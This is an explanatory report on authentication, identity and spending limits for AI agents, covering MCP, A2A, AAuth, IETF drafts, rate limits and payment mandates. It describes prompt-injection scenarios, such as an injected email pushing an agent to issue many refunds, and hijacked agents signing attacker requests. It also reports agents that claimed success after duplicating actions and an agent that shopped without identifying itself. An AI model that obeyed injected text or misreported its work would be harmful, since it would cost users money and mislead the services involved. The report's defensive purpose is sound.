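Many MCP servers stand between the agent and another service. A bookkeeping company, for instance, might run a server that lets agents work with a shop's payment account. In the simplest design, the server would forward the agent's token to the payment service.

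The ban on forwarding tokens addresses the confused deputy problem, in which someone exploits a program's authority for their own purposes. An agent that follows an injected instruction is one example of a confused deputy, and a server that forwards tokens can become another. The payment service may treat the token as already checked by the bookkeeping company, or treat the request as the company's own. Someone with a stolen token could then use the bookkeeping server to extract data. Forwarding also undermines rate limits and monitoring that depend on a token's intended recipient, and it makes the logs harder to interpret after an incident.

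The bookkeeping server must therefore refuse any token that isn't meant for it, and get a separate token from the payment service's authorization server. But the payment service often identifies the bookkeeping server by one fixed ID, whichever agent is calling, and may skip the consent screen once the shop's owner has approved that ID. An attacker who registers a program with the bookkeeping server and gets the owner to click a link could then exploit that approval. To prevent this, the bookkeeping server must ask the owner to approve each agent program separately before contacting the payment service.

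The payment service can't take over that duty, because it receives the same identifier for all of the bookkeeping company's agents. For the same reason, it can't cut off one badly behaved agent without cutting off the whole company.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

MCP began with no authentication requirements for remote servers. According to *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the protocol added OAuth in March 2025 and a check that a token was intended for the server receiving it in June 2025.

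The July 2026 revision mostly makes it harder for credentials to reach the wrong server. An agent may use many authorization servers, and a malicious one could trick the agent software into sending it a code issued by a legitimate one. If a response names its issuer, the software must now check that name against the one it expected. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, software must also keep the identifiers and secrets it gets from one authorization server separate from those of another. The revision also deprecates Dynamic Client Registration, though services may keep using it for at least twelve months.

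Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an assessment on the Agentic AI Foundation's website, concludes that these refinements introduce no fundamentally new authorization concepts. They apply established OAuth practice to a setting with many more parties. That seems right, and it means the revision does little to narrow an agent's permissions.

A change outside the authorization chapter may serve that purpose better. Every request to a remote server must now carry the tool's name in a header, a line at the top of the message. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that a gateway, a program that screens traffic before it reaches the server, can then act on a request without reading its body. A company could block the refund tool at the gateway while allowing payment lookups. The server rejects a request if the header and body don't match, so an agent can't get a refund through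 by labelling it as a lookup. The revision also supports headers that copy a tool's inputs, which could include the refund amount.

### Letting an employer decide

In the standard exchange, each user approves each server. A company with 500 employees and 12 servers could need 6,000 separate approvals, with no central record of them. *Enterprise-managed authorization*, an extension to MCP that became stable on 18 June 2026, lets the employer decide instead.

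The employee logs in to the agent software with a work account. The software asks the employer's identity provider, the system that handles staff logins, for permission to use a particular server. The identity provider checks the employee's group, role and any other conditions, and returns a signed statement. The software sends this statement to the server's authorization server, which verifies it and issues an access token. The employee never sees a consent screen for the server. Atlassian, which supports the extension, says the service's authorization server still controls the access tokens, so the service can issue a token with narrower access than the employer would allow.

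The employer can also withdraw access in one place. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, this takes effect immediately in all agent software. But in the sequence it describes, the identity provider is not involved in individual calls, so a token that the service has already issued would apparently keep working until it expires or the service cancels it.

Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) lists Claude and Visual Studio Code among the agent software that supports it, and Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase among the services. The identity provider, the agent software and the service must all support the extension for it to work, and it is never on by default. With it, employees see fewer prompts that they might approve without reading, but they also lose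 the chance to refuse. Someone who uses Dots or Muse at home has no employer to set the policy and still depends on the consent screen.

### Permission between agents

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google started, connects agents to other agents. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, each agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how callers authenticate. An early version of the specification made the receiving agent responsible for deciding what a caller may do, and left the caller to obtain credentials outside the protocol.

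An agent can also stop mid-task to ask for authorization, which the early version already allowed. If the lamp shop's agent asks a courier's agent to open a damage claim, the courier's agent might pause until somebody allows it to see the order. The agents pass the request back along the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. MCP's 403 reply can name a particular scope. But A2A does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). AGNTCY has an interest in pointing out this gap because it develops an identity system meant to fill it, but it also describes the omission as deliberate.

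### How many servers require a credential?

Nobody has a complete list of MCP servers, and available counts differ widely. Zhou and colleagues searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines connected to the internet. They found 28,715 candidate addresses, sent each the opening message of an MCP connection, and confirmed 7,973 live servers. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 confirmed servers and found one false positive. Of the confirmed servers, 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication, 29.00% used fixed tokens or API keys, and 30.45% used OAuth.

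*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) searched eleven sources for servers in July 2026, including code hosts and server directories. Its main result is that 91.8% of the 414 servers tested lacked OAuth. This figure has limits because the tests excluded servers that had answered the first contact with an authentication error, and a server without OAuth may still require an API key. A more useful figure comes from one of the study's four scans, in which 106 of 464 servers let callers use tools without a credential.

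*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) sampled servers from two public registries, where operators list them for others to use. The measurement dates from June 2025, before the latest revisions.

| Study | Where it looked | Live servers | Open without a credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Search engines for internet-connected machines | 7,973 | 3,233 (40.55%) |
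| Padilla, one scan | Eleven sources | 464 | 106 (22.8%) |
| Sohail | Two public registries | 76 | 7 (9.2%) |

Much of the difference probably comes from where the researchers looked. Internet-wide searches also find forgotten experiments, while a registry lists servers that somebody chose to publish. Many servers are also short-lived. Of those in Padilla's third scan, 41.6% had disappeared three days later.

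The hosting company seems to matter too. Smithery, which runs one of the two registries, puts an OAuth login in front of every server it hosts. Of the 56 Smithery servers that Sohail reached, 53 required authentication, three failed to connect, and none was open. Of the 20 servers hosted elsewhere, 10 required authentication and 7 were open. Sohail acknowledges that careful operators may simply prefer Smithery. But if Smithery's default explains even part of the gap, a few hosting companies could put many open servers behind a login by changing a setting.

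Requiring a login has a safety drawback because it keeps out anyone who wants to inspect a server's tool descriptions for hidden instructions before connecting an agent. Sohail could scan only the seven open servers, and found no hidden instructions in them. To allow inspection without a login, Sohail suggests a public, signed log of each server's tool descriptions.

### Do the open servers guard anything sensitive?

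An open server does harm only if its tools reach something that needs protection. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone query over 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The study doesn't report the sample size, so readers can't estimate what share of the 3,233 open servers carry a similar risk.

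Padilla's results suggest that the share of open servers that are dangerous is not negligible. The 640 servers confirmed in all four scans offered a total of 687 tools that could run commands on the host computer without access controls. An outsider who can run commands may be able to take over the machine. But one server can offer many such tools, and some of the machines may be disposable test systems with nothing on them. The evidence supports the claim that some open servers are dangerous, but it isn't yet enough to estimate how many.

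### Flaws in servers that use OAuth

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether 119 servers with OAuth had implemented it properly. All of them had at least one flaw. Their tool raised 379 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 325 of these as flaws after checking by hand. Nine of the flaws received entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

The most common problem, found on 114 servers, was that unknown software could register with any return address, which may allow an attacker to receive an authorization code meant for somebody else. On 81 servers, the authorization server did not require a sound PKCE check, so someone who intercepted a code might be able to use it. On 72, the consent screen did not show where the code would go. Many of these flaws can lead to account takeover, though an attacker would usually first have to get the user to open a link and approve a request.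 The researchers did not take over any real accounts.

The finding that every server was flawed applies to an unusual group. Of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, the researchers kept only the 1,118 that advertised Dynamic Client Registration, because they could test those without registering by hand. This selection makes the high rate of registration flaws unsurprising. They then removed duplicates, servers that didn't work, and 316 servers they couldn't reach because of strict enterprise access controls, which may well have been among the better protected.

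Poor OAuth implementations also occur outside agent services. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 100 ordinary OAuth providers, in which 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. MCP involves more strangers because its servers are built to accept software from developers who have no prior relationship with the operator. The July revision deprecates the registration method behind the most common flaw and requires consent screens to show the host name of the return address. Each operator still has to update its own server, and neither change affects a server that has no authorization at all.

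## How can a service tell that a caller is an agent?

A lamp shop could reasonably pay small refund claims from people at once but send claims from agents to a member of staff, because an agent can file a hundred claims in the time a person takes to fill in one form. To apply that rule, the shop has to know which claims come from agents. It also needs to know this after an incident if it wants to block a customer's agent but leave her account open.

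MCP gives a service at least an identifier for the agent software, but an agent that uses a website or an ordinary API key does not have to provide one.

### How agents blend in with people and other software

The impersonation problem most often arises when a customer's agent logs in to the lamp shop's website for her, and the site attributes everything in that session to the customer. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that businesses "may struggle to distinguish an agent from a human" in consumer settings, especially when users share their credentials. If twelve false refund claims came from one account, the shop couldn't tell from its records whether the customer or her agent made them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, expects the same difficulty in audits.

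Agents can also be hard to distinguish from other software. Auth0, a company that sells login systems, gives the example of a business that shares one OAuth client secret among five agents built by different teams. The service can't tell the agents apart, and cancelling the secret to stop one would stop all five. Salesforce describes a different problem, in which an agent connects with its own service credentials and the service can identify the agent but not its user. A payment service then couldn't check whether the clerk using the agent had the right to issue a refund.

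At a July 2026 meeting of an IETF working group on software identity, Karthik Rampalli described helper agents that act with the credentials of the agent that started them. According to the minutes, every request then looks to the service as if it came from the first agent. One participant asked how helpers could share a credential that is bound to a key, and another thought OAuth could already prevent some of the sharing.

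Survey data suggest that shared credentials are common. Postman, which makes tools for building APIs, surveyed nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives in 2026. According to Control Institute's summary, *AI Agent Identity vs. Shared API Keys*, a quarter of the organisations had agents calling their APIs in production, and about three in ten let agents use the same credentials as other programs. It is unclear whether the second figure is a share of all the organisations or only of those with agents in production. About four in ten hadn't worked out how agents should log in. Pogorelec (2026) reports the same figure in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*.

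Experience with APIs doesn't seem to stop companies from letting agents share ordinary credentials. Among companies that design their products around APIs, 43.2% allow it, compared with 23.0% of the rest. Postman cautions that this is only a correlation, and that respondents in the first group included more executives and directors, who may not know what their teams do. A year earlier, 46% of developers told Postman they worried about AI systems sharing or leaking API credentials.

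Fewer than a quarter of organisations keep a list of their agents or monitor what those agents do, and only 9% have a process for retiring them. Many deployers therefore couldn't give a service an accurate list of their agents if it asked for one.

### Signed web requests

Browsers and other web software traditionally identify themselves with a short text, such as a name and version, in a header called User-Agent. Any program can send any text there, so an agent can pass for Chrome by sending the same text Chrome does.

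A signature is much harder to copy. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one on its website. The agent software signs chosen parts of each request with the private key, and the service checks the signature against the public key. HTTP Message Signatures, an IETF standard from 2024, defines how to do this for web traffic in general. Web Bot Auth, a newer IETF group, is adapting the standard to automated traffic. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) adds a header called Signature-Agent, which lets the service find the right keys.

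Somewhat simplified, a request from the customer's agent to the lamp shop might look like this:

```
GET /orders/1042 HTTP/1.1
Host: lampshop.example
Signature-Agent: "https://agents.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
  created=1796428800;expires=1796429100;keyid="k7"
Signature: sig1=:dGhpcyBpcyBhbiBleGFtcGxl...:
```

The shop's server fetches the list of public keys from agents.example, finds the one called k7, and checks the signature and the expiry time. An impostor could copy the Signature-Agent line but couldn't sign new requests without the private key.

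The signature protects only the parts of the request that it covers. In this example it covers the name of the site and the Signature-Agent line, so someone who intercepted the request could attach the same signature to a different request to the lamp shop during the next five minutes. A service can reduce this risk by requiring signatures that also cover the page's address and the request's content.

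Signed requests suit agents that use a browser because they work alongside an ordinary login. The session shows whose account it is, and the signature shows that a particular company's software is using the account. Together they give the shop roughly the same information as a delegation token, although the signature doesn't prove that the customer agreed to anything.

The shop may also want to know what the software is for, since search engines and archives run automated programs too. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes a file in which the company states its identity, the software's purpose, the expected request rate and the keys it uses. The shop could check the stated rate against the actual traffic, but it would have to take the stated purpose largely on trust.

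### Workload identities

A company that runs many programs needs to tell them apart. A workload is a running piece of software, and a workload identity shows which one is calling. API Evangelist, a site that follows API standards, stresses that this identifies the software and not the user behind it. SPIFFE, a workload identity system, is already widely used. The IETF's WIMSE group, where Rampalli spoke, is turning the same model into a general standard, and *WIMSE Architecture* (2026) sets out the design.

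*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this would work for agents. When the lamp shop starts its support agent, an identity system gathers evidence about it, such as which machine it runs on and whether anyone has altered its code. If the evidence is satisfactory, the system issues a credential that ties a name, say `spiffe://lampshop.example/support-agent`, to a key that the agent software holds. The credential soon expires, and the system can repeat its checks at each renewal.

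The agent software can prove this identity when it connects to a service, by having both sides present certificates. That proof is strong, but it is lost if a gateway between them ends the connection and opens a new one. The software can instead sign each request. The signature passes through the gateway intact, but the service then has to check for copied requests.

With workload identities, each of Auth0's five agents would have its own name, and the service could block just one of them. A static API key doesn't allow this, and Kasselman and colleagues advise against using one to identify an agent. Cloud platforms already support separate identities within a customer's own systems. For instance, AWS describes a setup in which each agent has its own role and the logs record agents' activity separately from people's.

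The model fits some agents better than others. At the July meeting, one participant doubted that every agent is a workload and asked whether the term covers a program that has only an ID and a secret. A hobbyist's agent on a laptop may well have nothing more than that. The WIMSE group has also designed its own way of signing web requests, and the group's presenter confirmed that this method isn't aligned with Web Bot Auth. A service that deals with companies' programs as well as consumers' browser agents may therefore have to support two similar systems.

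### Tokens that identify the user and the agent

An ordinary access token can list both the user and the agent, as one from token exchange does. In the format that Kasselman and colleagues recommend, the support agent's token might contain:

```
{
  "client_id": "spiffe://lampshop.example/support-agent",
  "sub": "clerk-17",
  "aud": "https://pay.example",
  "scope": "refunds:write"
}
```

The field "client_id" identifies the agent, and "sub", short for subject, identifies the clerk. The payment service can check both before it issues a refund, so it can apply a lower refund limit to the agent.

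Both fields come from existing OAuth standards, so services wouldn't need a new kind of token. But neither field shows whether the software is an AI agent or a conventional program that issues refunds by fixed rules. The payment service would have to learn that from the software's registration or a published description.

### AAuth and its four modes of access

Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard published in 2012, thinks OAuth gives software too weak an identity for agents. Hardt (2026) points out in *AAuth Protocol* that each authorization server issues its own identifiers, so GitHub can't use a "client_id" from Google to identify a program. That was manageable when a human developer chose a program's connections in advance and registered it with each service, but agents may find services while they work. Hardt considers workload identity a partial answer because SPIFFE and WIMSE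 operate within a single enterprise's systems.

In AAuth, each running agent has a name such as `aauth:helper@agents.example`. An agent provider, often the developer, issues a token that ties the name to a signing key. The agent software signs every request, and any service can verify the signature, even if it has never dealt with that developer. People who run their own agents can act as their own providers.

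Two other parties may take part. A person server represents the user, collects her consent and confirms her identity. An access server applies the service's rules. Hardt combines these parties into four modes, which the lamp shop could use as follows.

| Mode | Parties | How the lamp shop would handle the customer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-based | Agent and service | It verifies the agent's signature and applies its own rules for that agent |
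| Resource-managed | Agent and service | It sends the customer to its own page to log in or agree, and may then give the agent a token |
| PS-asserted | Agent, service and person server | It gets confirmation of the customer's identity and consent from her person server, then applies its own rules |
| Federated | Agent, service, person server and access server | Its access server deals with her person server and decides whether to issue a token |

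The identity-based mode replaces an API key and would be enough for looking up lamp prices. The shop learns which agent is calling but nothing about the customer, so it couldn't safely pay a refund.

The PS-asserted mode can supply the missing information. The agent contacts the shop, which finds the address of the customer's person server in the agent's token. The shop gives the agent a signed note, addressed to that server, stating the access required. The agent takes the note to the person server, which obtains the customer's consent and returns a token with her identity and the access she approved. The agent presents this token to the shop, which can still refuse. The shop also keeps the customers of different person servers separate, so if a dishonest server vouches for "customer 12", the shop won't confuse that person with customer 12 at another server.

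Under an optional feature called missions, the agent describes in ordinary language what it intends to do, and the person server uses that description and the agent's history to evaluate later requests. Scopes don't capture the user's task, and missions partly address that weakness. While PAuth sends the task to every service involved, AAuth has the person server compare requests with the task on the user's behalf, so the shop wouldn't need to interpret it. However, the person server would accumulate a detailed record of what the user's agents do across many services.

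Every AAuth token expires, so each party can regularly reconsider whether to trust the agent. If tokens last an hour, the agent provider can stop vouching for a compromised agent at the next renewal, and the person server can refuse to issue a new token even when the service has detected nothing wrong.

### What the IETF draft asks of each party

Unlike Hardt, Kasselman and colleagues built their framework from existing standards. Lombardo, one of the six authors, recalls in *Assembly Required* that several standards groups were each looking at agents from their own perspective. The six work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. The latest version of their draft is from July 2026, and the WIMSE group has since adopted the draft as the basis of its own.

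The draft treats tools, services and data sources as one category, so the same rules apply to a bank's API and a small MCP server. The table lists the main duties.

| Party | Binding | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Have exactly one identifier and a credential tied to it; keep credentials away from the model; never treat a click in its own window as sufficient authorization | Request only the permissions the task needs |
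| Authorization server | | Refuse access or get the user's approval when it judges that a request needs explicit confirmation |
| Service | Consider the identities of both the agent and any user it acts for; stop honouring access after notice that it has ended | Reduce access when it receives a warning |
| Everyone running the system | Keep logs that reveal tampering; withhold the user's identity from unrelated services | Make it possible to reconstruct the whole chain of actions |

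A service can't verify the answers to MCP's confirmation questions. The draft's rule about clicks fixes this. If the clerk presses "approve" in the support agent's window, the agent software must turn that click into an approval that the authorization server can verify, for instance through a prompt on the clerk's phone. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol they suggest for such prompts is poorly suited to confirmations needed in the middle of a task.

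An agent's token can also leak inside a service. A payment service may pass a refund request through many small programs, any of which might write the token to a log. The draft recommends that the service exchange the agent's token on arrival for a transaction token, which is tied to one refund and its amount. A thief who found the transaction token couldn't use it for a larger refund or a new one.

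Each log entry must include the agent's identifier, the user if there is one, the requested action, the decision and the time. An investigator could then see which of the twelve false claims came through an agent.

Revocation is less reliable than the table may suggest, because services don't have to subscribe to notices of cancelled sessions. A service that receives a notice must act on it without undue delay, but one that doesn't subscribe might keep accepting a token until it expires.

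The draft also does not specify how an instruction in ordinary language becomes a list of permissions, or what rules a service should apply to agents. A payment service must take the support agent's identity into account and can use it to set special limits, but it may give agents the same limits as people.

Objections at the July meeting mostly concerned definitions. One participant opposed the draft at that stage because it conflated concepts, and another asked the group to separate agents from workloads. Services need more work than the standards do. According to API Evangelist, few API providers pass even one of the basic checks it draws from the draft, such as issuing a token for a particular user instead of a general integration account.

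### The research proposals behind agent IDs

Researchers had proposed identifiers for agents before these drafts appeared. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) compared them to the identifiers of individual aircraft. An ID would belong to one instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and would link to information about it, including any safety certification and whom to contact if it malfunctioned. They thought IDs were most warranted where AI systems could have large effects, such as by making payments or contacting people.

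*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the link between the agent and its user. It proposes three tokens: one identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and in the third the user delegates authority to the agent and states its limits. The tokens build on OAuth and OpenID Connect, a common standard for logging in. The paper also proposes translating permissions written in ordinary language into structured rules that people could inspect.

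The newer drafts cover parts of both proposals. The access token in Kasselman and colleagues' framework identifies both the user and the agent, as South and colleagues wanted, but an authorization server issues it and the user doesn't sign it. AAuth gives each running agent its own name, much like Chan and colleagues' instance IDs. The Web Bot Auth card supplies some of the accompanying information, but its announced contents are more about who the agent is and how to contact its operator than about its safety. For consumers, the FIDO Alliance, known for its work on passwordless logins, is looking at agent credentials tied to a user's identity. NIST describes that work as in its early phases.

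### A verified agent can still do harm

Signed requests have the same limit as key-bound tokens. A hijacked agent's software will sign the attacker's requests too. Checking the agent's code before issuing it a credential won't help, because the attack changes what the model reads and leaves the code intact.

Identification makes it easier to respond. The payment service can block that agent, contact its developer and look for similar requests from other shops that use it. Developers also have more reason to fix a weakness if services can trace the damage to their product. Identification works less well against fraudsters, who can abandon one domain name and register another. A service can deal with that by giving unfamiliar agents very little access at first, even if their signatures are valid.

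### Agents that don't identify themselves

All these systems depend on the agent's side cooperating. A browser agent that sends no signature and copies Chrome's User-Agent text looks much like a customer using Chrome. Amazon has complained that Perplexity's Comet browser shopped on its site without identifying itself. Special limits on declared agents could make the problem worse. If the lamp shop delays refund claims only from agents that declare themselves, their developers have a reason to stop declaring them.

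One option is to reward agents for identifying themselves. The shop could offer signed agents a direct way to file claims, or exempt them from the puzzles it uses to keep bots out. NIST reports broad recognition that the secure option must also be easy for consumers, or they will keep sharing their passwords. The shop could also look for behaviour typical of software, such as filling in a form within a fraction of a second. This will miss agents that avoid such behaviour, and may misidentify people who use password managers or accessibility tools as agents.

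For the most sensitive actions, a safeguard that applies to everyone is probably better than trying to detect agents. If a bank sends a prompt to the account holder's phone before it adds a new payee, the prompt reaches her whether she or an agent started the request. The bank then doesn't need to detect the agent, though its customers have to put up with the extra step.

### Privacy and small developers

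A stable identifier helps a service recognise an agent it has blocked, but it can also help several services track the same user. If a person's agent used one AAuth name at a pharmacy, a bank and a lamp shop, the three could link their records of her without knowing her real name. Signed requests under Web Bot Auth reveal less about each user when a large company runs the agent, because its customers can share the company's identity. People who run agents from their own domain names don't have this protection, since the domain may point directly to them.

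To reduce the exposure, Kasselman and colleagues recommend tokens that expire soon and contain as little personal information as possible. A token can also be a meaningless string that the service checks with the authorization server, which then discloses only what the service needs. However, these checks reveal to the authorization server when and where the user's agent is active.

Small developers worry about being shut out. Publishing a key on a website costs little, and neither Web Bot Auth nor AAuth requires a developer to register with every service first, but a busy shop may still accept agents only from a short list of companies it has heard of. If major services do the same, none of them would accept a new developer's valid signature, and the companies that maintain the lists would gain considerable power over who may build agents. The planners of the Web Bot Auth group anticipated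 this danger and wanted to avoid new choke points around the identity of non-browser software.

The protocol alone can't prevent this, because each service still decides which agents to admit. A fairer policy than a list of approved companies would let any agent with a valid signature do low-risk things, such as checking an order's status, and give it more access as it builds up a good record. That takes more work than keeping a list, so a small shop may prefer the list.

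## What can rate limits, spending caps and undo periods add?

An agent with a valid signature and the right scope can still issue the same refund four hundred times. The scope limits which kinds of operation the agent may perform, and the signature lets the service identify whom to block afterwards. The service also needs rate limits to restrict how many refunds the agent issues, spending caps to restrict how much money leaves the account, and undo periods to restrict how long the damage lasts.

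### Counting requests

A rate limit caps how many requests a caller may make in a given time. Many services set it with a rule called the token bucket. The tokens are counters unrelated to access tokens, so "credits" is a clearer word for them.

The service gives each caller a bucket that holds at most b credits, and adds r credits a second until the bucket is full. Each request uses one credit, and the service refuses any request that arrives when the bucket is empty. A caller that starts with a full bucket gains at most rt more credits over t seconds, so it can make at most b + rt requests in that time. With b = 10, r = 1 and t = 9, the maximum is 10 + 1 × 9 = 19 requests.

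The capacity b allows for bursts, such as an agent loading ten orders at once, while the refill rate r sets the long-run pace. Over a day the capacity hardly matters, because the same bucket allows 10 + 86,400 = 86,410 requests. That is enough for a runaway agent to refund every order a small shop has taken.

If each credential has its own bucket, a caller with k credentials can make k(b + rt) requests. Five helper agents with separate credentials could make 95 requests in those nine seconds. Separate credentials make agents easier to tell apart, but they also multiply the allowance. The service can add a second bucket for the shop's whole account, but one runaway agent could then empty it and leave the shop's other software waiting.

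A rate limit also cannot stop a single disastrous request. Closing the shop's payment account takes one request, and any limit above zero lets one request through.

### Making harmful requests cost more

A service can deduct more credits for riskier operations. Suppose a lookup uses one credit and a refund uses five. The agent's 19 credits would then cover three refunds and four lookups. The service can effectively ban an operation by requiring more than b credits for it, because the agent can never accumulate that many, however long it waits.

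The credits can also be money. The payment service might give the lamp shop's agent a refund allowance of $200 that refills at $50 an hour. The agent could then refund at most $200 + 8 × $50 = $600 in an eight-hour day. If an injected email demanded a hundred refunds of $40, five would go through at once and then one more every 48 minutes, which gives the staff time to notice. But the payment service can't tell an attack from a bad delivery by counting refunds, so if a courier dropped a crate of lamps and forty customers had genuine claims, most of them would have to wait too.

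A service can set a separate, much smaller quota for destructive actions. It might let an agent look up thousands of orders but delete only two a day. The service has to count deleted records rather than requests, because many APIs accept a long list of records in one request. It also has to count correctly when requests arrive together. Zhou and Zhang's Bounded Agents system tracks a session's history and budgets, but they note that its guarantee assumes it decides on requests one at a time. If a service checks two $40 refunds against the same remaining $40 at the same moment, it may pay both.

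A service's operator knows which operations delete data, but not how much that data matters to the customer. A scratch copy and a shop's only record of its orders may look identical to a database host, so the shop needs a way to set some of these limits itself.

### Telling an agent to slow down

When a caller exceeds a rate limit, the service normally replies with the code 429 and may add how many seconds to wait:

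```
HTTP/1.1 429 Too Many Requests
Retry-After: 30
```

Some services also report how much of the quota remains, so that software can slow down before its requests are refused. *HiveMind* (2026) presents a proxy for groups of agents that share a model provider's API. The proxy reads both the quota reports and the refusals, and pauses agents when the quota runs low. If a provider sends neither, the proxy keeps its own count.

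Agents seem to cope well with a clear refusal. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in a sandbox of six simulated services, including billing, mail and software deployment. Agents duplicated an action in only 0.4% of episodes where the service gave an unambiguous error, such as a 429 ("too many requests").

Problems can still arise when many callers wait the same length of time before retrying. In one test in *ContinuityBench* (2026), a model provider failed and 100 simultaneous requests moved to a backup that accepted only 15 a minute. The software retried every refused request after exactly two seconds, so the requests kept returning together and the backup's limit never reset. Adding a random amount to each delay spread out the requests and solved the problem. The same problem could occur when a hundred agents call a shop.

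In its availability report for May, the large code-hosting service GitHub (2026) attributed its rapid growth in traffic "in large part" to AI-assisted and agentic development. On 17 August, GitHub had an outage that lasted more than seven hours. Fedorov (2026) blamed a failure to add capacity in time, according to extracts from *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* reproduced in *GitHub Outage* (2026). Commits, the sets of code changes that developers save, had risen from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion a month since April.

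In its report for August, GitHub (2026) says that a bug in client software also caused excessive retries, which slowed the recovery. The company doesn't say that agents made those retries, so the outage is better evidence that agents add to a service's load than that they retry recklessly.

Conventional software can also fail to slow down when it hits a rate limit. On 5 May, GitHub's own systems hit an internal rate limit while starting new machines, but didn't back off because of the response code they received. About 13.5% of the jobs that requested a standard machine failed. A limit works much better when the service sends a response that callers are already built to handle.

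### When a retry repeats the action

A timeout, like the one on the $40 refund request, gives the agent less information than a 429 response, and the first request may still be in transit.

In the simplest case, where the service had completed the action and only the reply was lost, Li's six strongest models usually checked before trying again and duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. When the first request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56%, because their check found nothing yet. When the network delivered one request twice, the figure was 74%. Across Li's experiments, agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something. A rate limit would not prevent these duplicates, because any reasonable limit would allow two refunds.

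Li proved that checking alone cannot solve the problem. If the first request was lost, the agent must eventually send another to finish the task. But if the first was only delayed, it may still take effect after the second is sent, and the customer gets $80. Waiting works when the service guarantees a short maximum delay, but few do. In tests with delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour before checking still failed in 16% of episodes, and the average episode took about 50 minutes.

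An idempotency key, a number that lets a service recognise a repeated request, works better. When Li changed the simulated services to accept a key for every action that needed one, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delayed request created a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key out of the first attempt or made up a new one for the second.

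Some models have trouble choosing the right key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and showed them an invalid one. When the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna recovered safely in 39 of 40 trials. When the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key", Luna did so in 10 of 40. Two related models, Sol and Terra, made no mistakes under any description.

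Li suggests that agent software keep one key for each intended action, so that the choice isn't left to the model. The service still has to accept keys. In Li's tests, adding automatic retries without keys cut the share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

### Spending limits that travel with the payment

A shopping agent needs to pay businesses that have never dealt with it, so a quota at any one shop does little to limit its total spending. Two protocols attach the limit to the payment instead.

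The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google started, uses signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy particular goods. A payment mandate shows the card credential provider and the payment processor that the agent may pay for them.

Suppose a customer wants a lamp for less than $45 and lets her agent buy one when it finds a good price. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase works as follows:

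1. The agent drafts two open mandates that contain her conditions, such as the budget. She approves them on a trusted surface, a screen that no language model may operate.
2. The open mandates include the agent's public key, so another program can't use them. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still allows the agent to finish.
3. The agent finds a $40 lamp, and the shop signs a record of the checkout. The agent then signs closed mandates, which it ties to that exact checkout with a digital fingerprint.
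4. The credential supplier compares the payment with her conditions before it releases a payment credential. The shop compares the checkout with her conditions before it completes the sale. Both must use conventional code for these checks, even if they use AI elsewhere.

If an injected instruction makes the agent choose a $300 lamp, the purchase fails the checks. A shoddy $44 lamp would pass unless the user's conditions ruled it out. If she is present for the purchase, she can skip the open mandates and approve the final checkout herself.

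The agent could also try to use one open mandate at several shops. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting the mandate again unless it has received a rejection, but a hijacked agent may not obey. Each shop would see only its own $40 sale, so the credential supplier is best placed to record which mandates have been used.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which powered checkout inside ChatGPT, uses a simpler restriction. The agent's platform sends the card details and an allowance to the shop's payment processor, which returns a token. In the format that Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* sets out, the allowance for the lamp might be:

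```
{
  "reason": "one_time",
  "max_amount": 4500,
  "currency": "usd",
  "checkout_session_id": "cs_1042",
  "merchant_id": "lamp_shop",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-05T18:30:00Z"
}
```

The amount is in cents. The token allows one charge of up to $45, at the lamp shop, for this checkout, before half past six, so a thief who copied it could do little with it. But the allowance doesn't prove that the customer agreed to $45, so the shop and the processor depend on the platform to set the figure honestly. AP2 can provide that proof, though it also lets verifiers rely on agent providers they trust instead of the user's signature. An ACP allowance limits only one purchase. An agent that can obtain ten tokens can spend $450, so a monthly cap has to come from the platform or the card issuer.

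Neither protocol is widely used yet. AP2 is still at version 0.2. Google donated it in April 2026, as announced in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, and further standards work now goes to two FIDO working groups. As of 28 July, Lumar, which sells website scans, knew of long partner lists but no verified production deployment by an outside company.

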